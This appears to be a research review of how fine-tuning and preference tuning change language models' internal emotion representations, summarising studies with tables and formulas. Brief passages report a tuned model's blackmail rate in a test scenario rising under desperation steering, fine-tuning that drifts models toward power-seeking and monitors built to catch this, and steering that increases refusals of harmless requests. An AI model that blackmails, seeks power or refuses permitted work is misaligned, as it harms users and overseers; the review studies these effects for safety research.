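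Hollowell computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the activations about two-thirds of the way through the network across that emotion's stories, then subtracting the average for all 171 emotions. He also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues. He then found the principal components of the 171 vectors and compared the first two with human ratings that James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977 for 45 of these emotions.

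| Model | Match of first component with valence, base → tuned | Match of second component with arousal, base → tuned | First component's share of variance, base → tuned | Participation ratio, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.36 | 31.6% → 31.9% | 6.90 → 6.88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 → 0.78 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 29.8% → 29.2% | 7.34 → 7.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.67 → 0.58 | 26.7% → 27.3% | 8.39 → 8.27 |

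The first component's share changed by less than one percentage point between the base and tuned models at every size, and the participation ratio hardly moved. If tuning had collapsed the emotions onto a good–bad axis, the share would have risen sharply and the ratio would have dropped towards 1. These results therefore rule out a wholesale collapse of the emotion vectors in these models.

The correlations are consistent with a milder effect than collapse. At every model size, the match with valence rose and the match with arousal fell, although Hollowell had predicted that the match with arousal would rise. The second component's share of the variance also fell at every size, by an average of 0.3 points.

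Before analysing the new models, Hollowell decided to disregard any change in a correlation smaller than 0.15. The average changes were +0.056 for valence and −0.083 for arousal, so both fell below the threshold. Two other sets of human ratings, the larger of which covers 161 of the emotions, led to the same conclusion. But Hollowell points out that his threshold was much too strict, because it treats the base and tuned correlations as if they came from different emotions, when both come from the same 45. When he resampled those emotions and recalculated both correlations each time, the intervals for the average changes excluded zero. The changes are therefore probably real for these 45 emotions, but small.

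The size of the arousal effect also depends on the layer. Two-thirds of the 2B model's 26 layers is 17.33, which Hollowell rounded to layer 17. The base model's match with arousal was 0.66 at layer 18, compared with 0.50 at layer 17. His figures imply a match of about 0.46 for the tuned model at layer 18, so the drop there would be 0.20, which is above his threshold. In the 9B model, the drop was only 0.02.

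### Has arousal disappeared or moved?

A model can retain information about arousal even if its second component matches arousal less closely. Hollowell found that the second and third components together captured about as much arousal in each of the six models. On average, tuning also lowered the second component's share of the variance and raised the third's.

He then recalculated the components from only the 45 emotions with human ratings. Arousal now appeared on the third component in all six models, where it correlated with human ratings at 0.67 to 0.77. This included the tuned 2B model, whose second component had correlated with arousal at only 0.36 before. Scores on different principal components are uncorrelated, so the match doesn't come from whatever the first component captures, which is presumably valence again. It is therefore better evidence of a separate arousal dimension than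 an ordinary correlation would be.

The order of the components is unstable in both kinds of model. The second and third components of the 45 emotions had nearly equal variance, and when Hollowell resampled the emotions, arousal was the second component in a quarter to a third of the draws. A researcher who compared only the second component before and after tuning could mistake a change in order for the loss of a dimension.

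Hollowell also checked whether the first component correlated with arousal ratings and the second with valence ratings. On average, tuning raised the first correlation by 0.04 and lowered the second by 0.09. He reports the changes but not the starting values, so it is unclear whether the components mixed valence and arousal more or less after tuning.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because it includes no checkpoint between the base releases and the final instruction-tuned ones. Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning could have had opposite effects that partly cancelled out.

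### Which layers and emotions changed most

Hollowell calculated the cosine between every pair of emotions in each model, and the base and tuned results agreed at above 0.99 at every model size. He thinks this fits the persona selection model, an account by researchers at Anthropic in which tuning brings out one of the many characters a base model can already portray. If the tuned model can still portray the others, the full range of emotions remains useful for portraying them.

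The tables disagreed more in later layers. In the 27B models, the disagreement, measured as one minus the correlation between the two tables, was below 0.01 at layer 43 but 0.18 at layer 45, the last one. The arrangement of emotions in the base model's final layer differed from that in its earlier layers, while the tuned model's arrangement hardly changed in the final layer. A study that compared only final layers would greatly overestimate how much tuning had changed the rest of the network.

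The fixed word vectors barely changed with tuning. Their match with valence ratings was 0.485 in both the base and tuned 2B models, and 0.479 in both 27B models. If Gemma 3 behaves like Gemma 2, the evaluation, vibrancy and activity components that Kozlowski and colleagues found in the word vectors of tuned Gemma 3 models may mostly date from before tuning.

Tuning moved some emotions much further than others. *Regretful*, *guilty* and *remorseful* were among those that moved furthest at every size, and at 27B, *vindictive*, *vengeful* and *spiteful* moved furthest of all. More arousing emotions also tended to move further. However, Hollowell fitted a formula to the 2B models using arousal and one other property, and it predicted the ranking at 27B poorly, so arousal explains little of the pattern.

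He also measured how strongly the models' activations pointed towards each emotion while they read neutral dialogues. At 27B, tuning lowered the readings for *nostalgic*, *regretful* and *guilty*, and raised those for *resigned*, *docile*, *indifferent*, *patient* and *nervous*. Several of the emotions that rose suggest weakness or stillness, so tuning may have made this model's default state more subdued. But that would be a shift in the average, and the model could still distinguish strong from weak and lively from still. The smaller models shifted differently, and their changes had correlations of only 0.23 and 0.17 with those at 27B.

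### Why Claude and an untuned Gemma are not a before-and-after pair

Hollowell's earlier study, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, shows that an unmatched comparison can mislead. It applies the same method to only the 27B base model and compares the results with those Anthropic's researchers reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a tuned model. The table adds the tuned Gemma model from the later study.

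| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B base | Gemma 2 27B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component's share | About 27% | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| Second component's share | About 14% | 13.4% | 12.9% |
| Match with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Match with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

In the matched Gemma pair, the correlation with arousal fell by 0.09 after tuning. The first two columns show no change in arousal and a 0.09 rise in the correlation with valence, but they compare Claude with Gemma. Those models come from different developers and model families, and either difference could raise or lower a correlation as much as tuning does. Anthropic also hasn't published its stories or said how many layers Claude has, so Hollowell had to generate new stories with the same prompts and could only approximate the original choice of layer.

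The arousal result was already unstable in the base model. Hollowell counted an axis as replicated only if it held up across different sets of emotions and different layers. Valence met this standard, but arousal did not, because its match reached 0.67 only with all 171 emotions and only in the later layers. Arousal also depended more on the network's computation, since its match rose from 0.18 in the word vectors to 0.67 at layer 31, while the match with valence started at 0.48. An arousal axis that appears in some analyses of a tuned model but not in others may therefore have been just as unreliable before tuning.

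### How distinct are the emotions overall?

Jeong compared three other pairs of base and tuned models, scoring each model by the average cosine between 20 emotions. A lower score means the model separates the emotions better.

| Model | Stories the model wrote, base → tuned | Passages the model read, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.633 → 0.441 | 0.668 → 0.596 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.531 → 0.493 | 0.630 → 0.606 |
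| Mistral 7B | 0.439 → 0.442 | 0.597 → 0.601 |

The small Llama model improved a lot, the larger one improved slightly, and Mistral did not change. Jeong concludes that the effect depends on the model family, and that RLHF strengthens the distinctions a model makes between emotions when it writes but does not much change how it represents emotions in text it reads.

Comparing these pairs can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of instruction tuning either. Base models also follow instructions less reliably, so some of the small Llama model's improvement may have come from writing stories that fit the requested emotion better. The scores for fixed passages avoid that problem, and they changed by at most 0.07.

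None of the three pairs shows emotions merging after tuning, but this score could not detect a collapse onto the good–bad axis. If a model had ten pleasant emotions pointing in one direction and ten unpleasant ones pointing in the opposite direction, the cosine would be 1 within each group and −1 between the groups. The average over all pairs would be −0.05, a better score than any real model's. Jeong found no negative cosines between opposites such as *happy* and *sad*, so his models are far from this extreme. But tuning could still lower the average only by pushing pleasant and unpleasant emotions further apart. Averaging only over emotions with similar valence, such as anger, fear and sadness, would show whether the other distinctions had also improved.

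### The missing comparison for strength

*Emotions Where Art Thou* comes closest to testing strength before and after tuning. Hollowell, who discusses it in both of his papers, reports that its leading components resemble valence and dominance, and that the order of emotions along the top components stayed much the same after tuning in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2. If one of those components is dominance, tuning preserved it in two model families.

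This is encouraging but weak evidence. The comparison covers fewer emotions than Hollowell's, has no significance test, and relies on a qualitative judgment that a component looks like dominance, though it could mostly reflect valence. The study also compared emotions in synthetic sentences with the same emotions in text written by people. Across the two kinds of text, the tuned models placed the emotions in more similar positions overall than the base models did, but distorted the distances between neighbouring emotions more. A finer dimension such as strength would have to separate those neighbours.

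Hollowell describes two more comparisons of base and tuned models. Jingxiang Zhang and Lujia Zhong trained probes to distinguish six emotions and a neutral class, and accuracy differed by only a few percentage points between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. A team that included Cameron Berg found a direction for pain in 25 models, and it separated painful sentences from matched controls about equally well in base and tuned models. But a classifier can distinguish six emotions without a general representation of potency, and pain is only one kind of unpleasantness. Nobody seems to have probed for potency and activity at each stage of training while keeping the evaluation fixed.

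### Does preference tuning reduce the number of dimensions?

More general studies can show whether tuning tends to compress a model's activations. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied Tülu 3.1, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 8B. Tülu 3.1 has separate checkpoints for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

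The researchers recorded the final layer's activations at the last token of many pieces of text. They then calculated the effective rank, a measure of effective dimensionality similar to the participation ratio:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the variance on component $k$. The effective rank has the same range as the participation ratio but gives more weight to directions with little variance.

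The effective rank rose steadily during SFT and again during DPO, then fell during training with verifiable rewards, so preference tuning spread this model's activations over more directions. Li and colleagues relate the increase during DPO to contrastive learning, in which a network learns to separate matching from non-matching examples. The DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example, and earlier work on image models found that contrastive training makes their representations more complex.

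A rising effective rank is evidence against a general collapse of the activations, but tuning could still erase potency and activity while the rank rises. Suppose a model's activations have 100 directions with equal variance, and two of them are potency and activity. If tuning erases those two and adds ten new directions of the same size for document formatting, the effective rank rises from 100 to 108. If tuning instead leaves potency and activity alone but multiplies the variance of one unrelated direction by 100, the effective rank falls to about 20, although the model represents both exactly as before.

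In Hollowell's results, the participation ratio and the match with valence or arousal do not always change together. In the 2B model, the second component's match with arousal fell by 0.14, while the participation ratio fell only from 6.90 to 6.88. Between the 2B and 27B base models, the ratio rose by about 1.5, while the match with valence hardly changed.

Li and colleagues also show that directions with little variance can matter a lot. They tested base models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, after deleting parts of the models' activations. OLMo 2 7B normally answered 97.0% correctly. It still reached 96.6% without its ten highest-variance directions, but fell to 15.5% with only those ten. If a model stores strength in one of the many low-variance directions, losing that direction would barely affect the overall rank, even though the model might need it to tell a hero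 from a pacifist.

### Does tuning weaken the paths through the network?

The weights themselves can show whether tuning reduces a layer's capacity to pass on some kinds of information. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, examined 12 chains of training, each of which starts from a base model with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The chains include the SFT, DPO and verifiable-reward stages of OLMo 2 7B. The researchers split each weight matrix into three parts with singular value decomposition:

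$$W = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are the input directions the matrix reads from, and the columns of $U$ are the output directions it writes to. Each singular value on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ is the gain from one input direction to its corresponding output direction, or how much the matrix amplifies or weakens a signal between them.

Tuning hardly changed the relative sizes of the gains. The cosine between the lists of singular values before and after training exceeded 0.9999 at every step in every chain. Most of the change either rotated the paths, so that a layer sent existing inputs to different outputs, or let the layer use directions it had previously ignored.

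Qi and colleagues then removed only the part of each weight update that changed the gains. They tested the resulting models on five maths benchmarks, counting only the 25 training steps that had raised the average score by at least one point. In 24 of these, the altered model scored within 4.3 points of the fully tuned one. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1 lost 20.3 points.

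Rotation alone can weaken a dimension, even when the gains stay almost constant. Suppose a layer has one path with a gain of 10 and another with a gain of 0.1, and the base model sends potency along the first and a detail of punctuation along the second. If tuning swaps the two inputs, the potency signal becomes 100 times weaker, but the singular values are still 10 and 0.1. Qi and colleagues studied only weights, so their results can't show whether potency weakens in this way.

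In their results, when SFT was followed by reinforcement learning, a category in which they include DPO, SFT accounted for nearly all of the weight change. The later step's change was between 0.004 and 0.17 times the size of the total. A small update can still have a large effect on behaviour, but most of the weight difference between a base model and its final tuned version probably comes from imitation during SFT.

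### Imitation moves the geometry more than preferences do

Wang and colleagues compared the effects of SFT and DPO in their own versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They studied two behaviours, getting stuck in repetition and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each behaviour, they selected a few dozen internal units whose activity predicted it, then found the main directions of variation among those units. They then trained models to show more or less of the behaviour and measured how far these directions moved, using the overlap between the subspaces they span before and after training. An overlap of 1 means the two subspaces are identical.

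| Training | Overlap with the base model's subspace | Average angle from it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.92–0.96 | 4–10° |
| SFT only | 0.69–0.80 | 22–28° |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.60–0.72 | 29–36° |

Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behaviour's geometry, while reward optimisation mostly reweights it. They use "reweights" to mean that the directions stay in place, but the model enters the corresponding states more or less often, or those states affect its output more or less strongly. Their measurements of where the directions lie were consistent, but their measurements of how the model used them varied between conditions. The evidence that DPO leaves the directions in place is therefore stronger than the evidence for what it changes.

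If affective meaning follows the same pattern, DPO would leave the directions for strength and liveliness largely intact but change how much they influence the model's answers. A tuned model might then give ratings that blur the three dimensions together, or write in a narrow emotional range, while a probe could still recover all three. Any damage to the representations themselves would more likely come from SFT, even though SFT doesn't compare better and worse answers.

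Developers usually apply DPO after SFT, however, and in all four of Wang and colleagues' settings, the subspace ended up further from the base model's after both stages than after SFT alone. Even after both stages, the base model's subspace still separated examples of the behaviour from other examples 71% to 90% as well as the tuned model's own subspace did.

Qi and colleagues found no such clear difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in the weights. In one controlled comparison, they looked at two versions of Qwen3 14B trained from the same starting point, one with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning, and found that the weight updates were nearly identical in size and direction. They suspect that the data and the amount of training matter more than the name of the method. The two results may be compatible, because the reinforcement-learning version of Qwen3 learned reasoning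 through a different algorithm from DPO, and similar changes in weights can have different effects on the activations behind a particular behaviour. Still, the results make it risky to assume that DPO will preserve potency just because it preserved the directions for repetition and sycophancy.

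## Does reward training build on a good-bad direction the model already has?

Reward training probably does build, at least in part, on a good–bad direction the model already has. Experiments with programmed rewards and with DPO both suggest that training ties a model's behaviour more closely to this direction in its activations. This fits the earlier evidence that DPO mostly changes how strongly existing directions influence a model's answers. These experiments support a special role for evaluation, but they don't by themselves show a collapse, because a model can rely more on one direction without losing the others.

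### A maze without good or bad words

Preference data are full of pleasant and unpleasant language, which could strengthen a model's good–bad direction regardless of the reward. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to remove this influence with a task in which nothing looks good or bad. They trained several language models to navigate a maze whose tiles are emoji with little emotional meaning, such as a ruler and a receipt. One emoji (called Gold in the paper) earns a reward, another (Mold) brings a penalty, and the third (Path) brings a very small penalty per step. The model never sees these names. At each turn, it reads its coordinates and the emoji on each side, then answers with a compass direction. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, according to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical review of such experiments.

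After training, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the trajectories that ended on each kind of tile. The vector for reward is

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{Gold}} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{Gold}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{Mold}} + \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{Path}}\right)$$

and the vector for punishment swaps Gold and Mold. They computed the same vectors in the model before maze training as controls.

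The trained model's two vectors were almost exactly opposite at one layer near the output, with a cosine of −0.947, but their average cosine over all layers was −0.210. The formula produces some opposition because each vector subtracts part of what the other adds. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5, so of the two figures, only the best layer's is more negative than this baseline. The team also subtracted the Path average alone, where equal distances would give a cosine of +0.5, and the vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

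The opposition grows as the model learns. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training with the released settings. The lowest cosine fell from −0.573 to −0.948, while the average reward rose from −40.1 to −4.4. In a second run with smaller batches, the model learned less and the cosine reached only −0.694. Africa's replication, *functional-wellbeing*, also found that the two representations rotate into opposite directions during training.

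### What the reward and punishment vectors do

Han and colleagues then added each vector to the model's activations on tasks unrelated to mazes. The punishment vector made the model's words more negative and lowered its stated confidence. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests and backtrack more often, abandoning a line of reasoning and starting again. The reward vector had the opposite effects. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) points out that confidence, backtracking and refusals change together.

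Even without steering, the reward vector was more active when a model answered maths and general-knowledge questions correctly than when it answered incorrectly. This held among answers given with similar confidence. Han and colleagues call the direction a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

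The effects survived when the researchers swapped which emoji earned the reward, so they don't come from an association with a particular emoji. They also held across model sizes and families, across reinforcement learning algorithms, and with or without earlier instruction tuning. Training all the weights or only a small set of added ones made no important difference.

The effects largely persisted in a control that used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. A model may therefore use this direction whenever it learns to do a task well, whether or not it receives a reward. The maze also involves no human preferences between answers, so it can only suggest what preference tuning might do.

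### Was the direction there before tuning?

The maze-trained vectors had the same kinds of effects on models that had not been trained on the maze, so maze training cannot have created the direction from nothing. The abstract of the conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, bases its case for a pre-existing axis on this result. The result does not establish that the axis comes from pretraining, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned before maze training.

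The better evidence is that Han and colleagues also found the effects in models that had only been pretrained. This is plausible because ordinary text often describes people succeeding and failing, and a model that tracks which is happening can better predict what comes next.

Even so, steering a base model shows only that the direction can affect its output. The punishment vector promotes words for things like failure and impossibility, so adding it could make answers gloomier in any model that turns activations into words in nearly the same way, even one that normally makes little use of the direction.

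Li and colleagues tested this difference with another maze, in which an unavoidable wind carries the model onto a tile worth plus or minus 15 points. In some episodes, the model reads three steps beforehand where the wind will take it. The researchers fitted a direction that separates good from bad outcomes, then either added it to the activations or removed it.

In Qwen3-4B-Instruct before maze training, adding the good–bad direction changed 3.8% of moves, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1%. But removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference between the model's reactions to good and bad announcements by only 2%. After maze training, the same removal reduced that difference by 19%. The direction also predicted the reward still available in an episode much better than before. In this one training run, reinforcement learning made the model depend more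 on a good–bad direction that already existed but had little effect in this task.

### Good, successful or in control?

The welfare axis may not be the evaluation dimension of affective meaning. A thief who gets away with a robbery has succeeded, but people still rate *thief* as bad. Williams reports a cosine of only 0.12 between the axis and the main good–bad component of the model's emotion vectors. Chance would typically give about 0.02 in a model of this size, and the reward and punishment vectors fell on the pleasant and unpleasant sides respectively, which the control vectors did not. But less than 2% of the axis's squared length lies along the emotional good–bad direction, so the two are very different even if both are called "valence".

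The vectors may also contain potency. Failure, impossibility, doubt and refusal all suggest weakness as much as badness. Comparing the punishment vector with the vectors for anger and fear would help test this. If it lay closer to fear, which is lower in dominance than anger, training would have built on a mixture of badness and weakness. Refusals don't reliably show which dimension is involved, since pushing Llama 3.1 8B towards low arousal also made it refuse more.

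*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* distinguishes noticing a failure from reacting to it with gloom or excessive doubt, and the axis may combine the two even within success and failure. Moving a failing model up the axis might improve its tone by making it less able to notice that it was failing. Williams adds that the states in such experiments could be preferences or value judgements, neither of which has to work like a pleasant or unpleasant feeling.

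The history of an outcome also matters. Li and colleagues fitted a direction on episodes with an announcement. It ranked a good outcome above a bad one 83% of the time in new episodes with an announcement but only 58% of the time in episodes without one, where chance is 50%. The model had just read the same score change in both cases, so a pure good–bad reading of the outcome should have been the same. Switching from a numerical score to a sentence made much less difference. Maze training reduced the dependence on history but did not remove it. With vectors extracted by Han and colleagues' procedure, the share of above-chance performance that carried over between histories rose from 22% to 75%.

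### How valence comes to influence choices

The maze studies used programmed rewards, but Berg and Kaiser tracked a valence direction through DPO training. They built it from short first-person passages written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which described four pleasant states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four unpleasant ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). The vector is the average activation for the pleasant passages minus the average for the unpleasant ones, after removing the ten directions along which activations for neutral passages varied most.

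The model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names such as K7 and M2, writing a few sentences about each visit. The researchers added the vector during visits to one zone, switched it off, and asked the model to choose which zone to continue in. Positive steering made the model favour the steered zone, but this may have been because steering produced more cheerful descriptions. In a stricter version, the model wrote every description without steering. The researchers then reprocessed this text and added the vector only while the model read the passages about one zone, so the model's stored activations differed between conditions even though the words were identical.

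Those hidden differences still affected the choice in five of the seven models. When the researchers combined this question with one about which zone to avoid, the valence vector had a larger effect in all seven models than any of 24 random directions. In a separate test, OLMo 2 32B could use a tool to cancel an unexplained adjustment to its activations. It did so on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, about 7% under random directions, and 4–5% under positive steering.

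The induced state seems to belong to the zone more than to the visitor. Steering passages about visits by a person called Maya moved the model's own choice about as much, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. This makes the effect closer to evaluation, a judgment of the thing itself, than to valence in the sense of how someone feels.

Berg and Kaiser did not fully control for arousal or dominance. Their directions for large–small and fast–slow were nearly at right angles to valence and had smaller effects on choice, which is some evidence that strength and liveliness matter less. But physical size and speed are only rough stand-ins for feeling powerful or excited. The valence vector also draws on pleasant emotions that are calm, such as contentment, relief and serenity, and unpleasant ones that are tense, such as distress, frustration and dread. Several of the unpleasant states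 also involve a loss of control, so the vector probably contains some calmness and dominance as well as pleasantness. Adding passages about excitement, boredom and anger would help separate these qualities.

The most relevant result for preference tuning comes from comparing the training stages of OLMo 2 32B. Hidden valence had almost no influence on choice in the base model and a small influence after SFT. Most of the increase came with DPO, and the last stage reduced the effect slightly. The valence vectors built separately at each checkpoint pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines close to 1, so DPO seems to have changed how the model uses that direction much more than the direction itself.

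Part of the increase could reflect a general improvement in answering the question. The base model also made little use of the visible descriptions, even when steering had made one zone sound much nicer than the other, so it may have been bad at choosing. That explanation is weaker for the step from SFT to DPO, because the SFT model had already learned to follow instructions. Testing arousal and dominance vectors on the same checkpoints would show whether DPO strengthened the influence of valence in particular or of every affective direction.

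### Relying on one axis without losing the others

Suppose a model's activations store evaluation, potency and activity as three uncorrelated numbers with equal variance, and that its choice between two options depends on a score:

$$s = w_E E + w_P P + w_A A$$

If all three weights are 1, each dimension accounts for a third of the variance in the score. If tuning raises $w_E$ to 5, evaluation accounts for 25/27 of it, or 93%. The choices now look almost one-dimensional, and pushing the activations towards "good" changes the score five times as much as an equal push towards "strong". But a probe can still recover $P$ and $A$ from the activations as accurately as before, and the model can give them more weight when someone asks which of two animals is stronger.

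In a representational collapse, $P$ and $A$ would shrink or become copies of $E$. Steering experiments mainly measure the weights, such as $w_E$. A larger $w_E$ would produce the growing influence seen for valence under DPO and for the good–bad direction under maze training.

Heavy use of one axis could still weaken the others over many updates. Running potency and activity probes before and after training on the maze would test this with little compute, since Li and colleagues' run took about 100 training steps on a model with four billion parameters.

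A good–bad axis cannot explain how emotional steering changed the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a tuned model. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* reports that when Anthropic's researchers steered the model towards desperation, its rate of blackmail in a test scenario rose from 22% to 72%. But Williams notes that steering it towards either happiness or sadness lowered the rate. Sadness and desperation are both unpleasant, so the model's behaviour must depend on some other difference between them. That difference could be arousal, though the two emotions differ in other ways as well.

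### Drift along one axis in harmful fine-tuning

The result that sounds most like a collapse comes from supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and it begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

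The researchers built directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured how far each model's average activation moved along each direction. Across 48 training runs, one axis explained 78.6% of the variance in these movements, compared with the 14% expected if the seven traits had moved independently and by similar amounts. Movement along this axis shifted activations away from harmlessness and helpfulness and toward power-seeking.

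This concentration is partly a general effect of fine-tuning. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on harmless maths problems moved the average activation in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. The axis describes only how that average moved, so the model might still separate heroes from pacifists as well as before. The researchers also took their trait directions from each model before fine-tuning and kept them fixed, so the 78.6% figure does not measure whether any trait became harder to represent.

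The smaller movements were still informative. Two of the Llama runs moved almost equally far along the main axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The full profile of seven traits distinguished the two runs. Monitors that used all seven traits missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints in held-out datasets and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

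## Do tuned models blur the three dimensions when they rate words or write?

A tuned model's answers could blur the three dimensions even if its activations keep them separate. There is little sign of this in ratings. Tuned models match people less closely on arousal and dominance than on valence, but in the few cases where the data allow a check, their arousal and dominance ratings don't just repeat their valence ratings. There is stronger evidence that tuned models write with a narrower emotional range. They write with much less emotional intensity than users ask for, and one comparison of training stages found that preference tuning reduced the range of sentiment in summaries.

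### The closest test of rating collapse

In *Affective connotations according to LLMs*, Combs, Dametto and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 to rate identities, behaviours, modifiers and settings, the kinds of words in an EPA dictionary, in American English, French and German. They then compared the results with human ratings. The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's but tended to be too extreme. The models generally did better in English, though this depended on the dimension and the kind of word. The correlations between the dimensions only loosely resembled those in the human ratings.

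A loose resemblance is compatible with rating collapse but does not establish it. Suppose people's evaluation ratings correlate at 0.4 with their potency ratings and at 0.1 with their activity ratings. A model with correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 would have collapsed. A model with correlations of 0.1 and 0.4 would also differ from people, but its dimensions would be no more correlated overall than theirs. Combs and colleagues also compared the models only with people, not with base models, so any difference could have arisen before preference tuning.

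*Cultura Ignota*, a 2026 conference paper, leaves the same question open for newer models. It compares EPA ratings from five chatbots (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini) with human ratings collected between 1980 and 2015 in North America, Asia, Africa and Europe. The chatbots' ratings differed from those of every culture in the comparison. But a model can rate *politician* or *abuse* unusually and still use all three dimensions fully, as the Moroccan raters did when they rated *abuse* as weak. Some of the difference may come from the decade or more between the human ratings and the chatbots'.

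### How extreme ratings change the correlations

Exaggerated ratings can make dimensions look more or less closely related than they are. This happens when a model exaggerates some words more than others, or when ratings pile up at the ends of the scale. If the model doubled every rating's distance from the midpoint, the correlations between dimensions would stay the same.

Suppose people give four words these evaluation and potency ratings: *hero* (2, 2), *pacifist* (2, −2), *tyrant* (−2, 2) and *coward* (−2, −2). The two dimensions are uncorrelated. Now suppose a model rates *hero* (4, 4) and *coward* (−4, −4) but matches people's ratings of the other two words. The correlation rises to 0.6, although the model still rates *tyrant* as strong and *pacifist* as weak. A model might do this if it were more confident about words that are both good and strong or both bad and weak.

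Ratings at the ends of the scale can also hide a collapse. If ratings on two scales follow bell curves around the midpoint with correlation $r$, and a model moves every rating to the nearer end, the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.59, and one of 0.5 falls to 0.33. A model whose ratings were all "extremely strong" or "extremely weak" could therefore appear to have more independent dimensions than it would on a finer scale.

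In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) avoided such coarse ratings by averaging the numbers on the scale, weighting each by the model's probability of giving it. They tested eight models on the Glasgow norms, a set of human ratings for 5,553 English words. The averages generally matched these ratings better than the single most probable number did.

Even with this method, not every model exaggerated the differences between words. People rated *bicycle* at 6.81 for concreteness and *bid* at 3.42, a gap of about 3.4 points. GPT-4o gave 7 and 2.96, a gap of about 4 points, but the small Llama 3.2 3B model rated the two words almost the same, at 4.73 and 4.50. If it compressed potency ratings as much, rounding them to whole numbers would erase most of the remaining differences.

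### Arousal ratings

Models match people's ratings less closely for arousal than for valence. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) ran each of five models 20 times, treating each run as a separate participant. For one widely used list of English words, GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. The prompts told the models to use the full range of the scale, so we can't tell from these results how extreme the ratings would be without that instruction.

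The team also collected ratings of images. GPT-4o gave high arousal ratings to both pleasant and unpleasant images, so its arousal ratings plotted against its valence ratings formed a V broadly similar to the human one. A bent good–bad line could produce this pattern, as it could the V-shaped maps of emotions in activations. The points would then lie almost exactly on the V, whereas if GPT-4o rated arousal separately from valence, they would scatter around it. Comparing the scatter in GPT-4o's ratings with that in people's would show whether GPT-4o had collapsed the two dimensions.

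Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten instruction-tuned models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, five times each. They split the variance in each property's ratings into words' average ratings across models, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, consistent disagreements between models about particular words, and random variation between repeats. The consistent disagreements about particular words accounted for only 4.8% of the variance in valence ratings but 22.6% in arousal ratings.

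The ten models disagree much more about arousal than about valence, so they probably don't all derive arousal from valence by the same rule. But each could be using a different rule. If one treated arousal as pleasant excitement and another as distress, they would disagree about *party* and *murder* even if neither distinguished arousal from valence. Some models may also have misread the scale, because it ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm. Kriegmair and Wulff reversed the numbers afterwards, but this could not correct the ratings of a model that had misread the scale for only some words.

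A more direct test would use the same data to predict each model's arousal ratings from its own valence ratings. The 14 properties did not include dominance, so testing that dimension would require new ratings.

### Dominance ratings from ChatGPT in 2023

An early version of ChatGPT rated dominance poorly until researchers defined the term. In February and March 2023, Broekens, Hilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models*, asked it to rate short descriptions of situations. On 20 of them, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.98 for valence and 0.91 for arousal, but at −0.39 for dominance. When the researchers added a sentence defining dominance as how much control the main person in the situation has, the correlation for dominance rose to 0.93 on the same 20 situations. It was 0.82 on the full set of 120.

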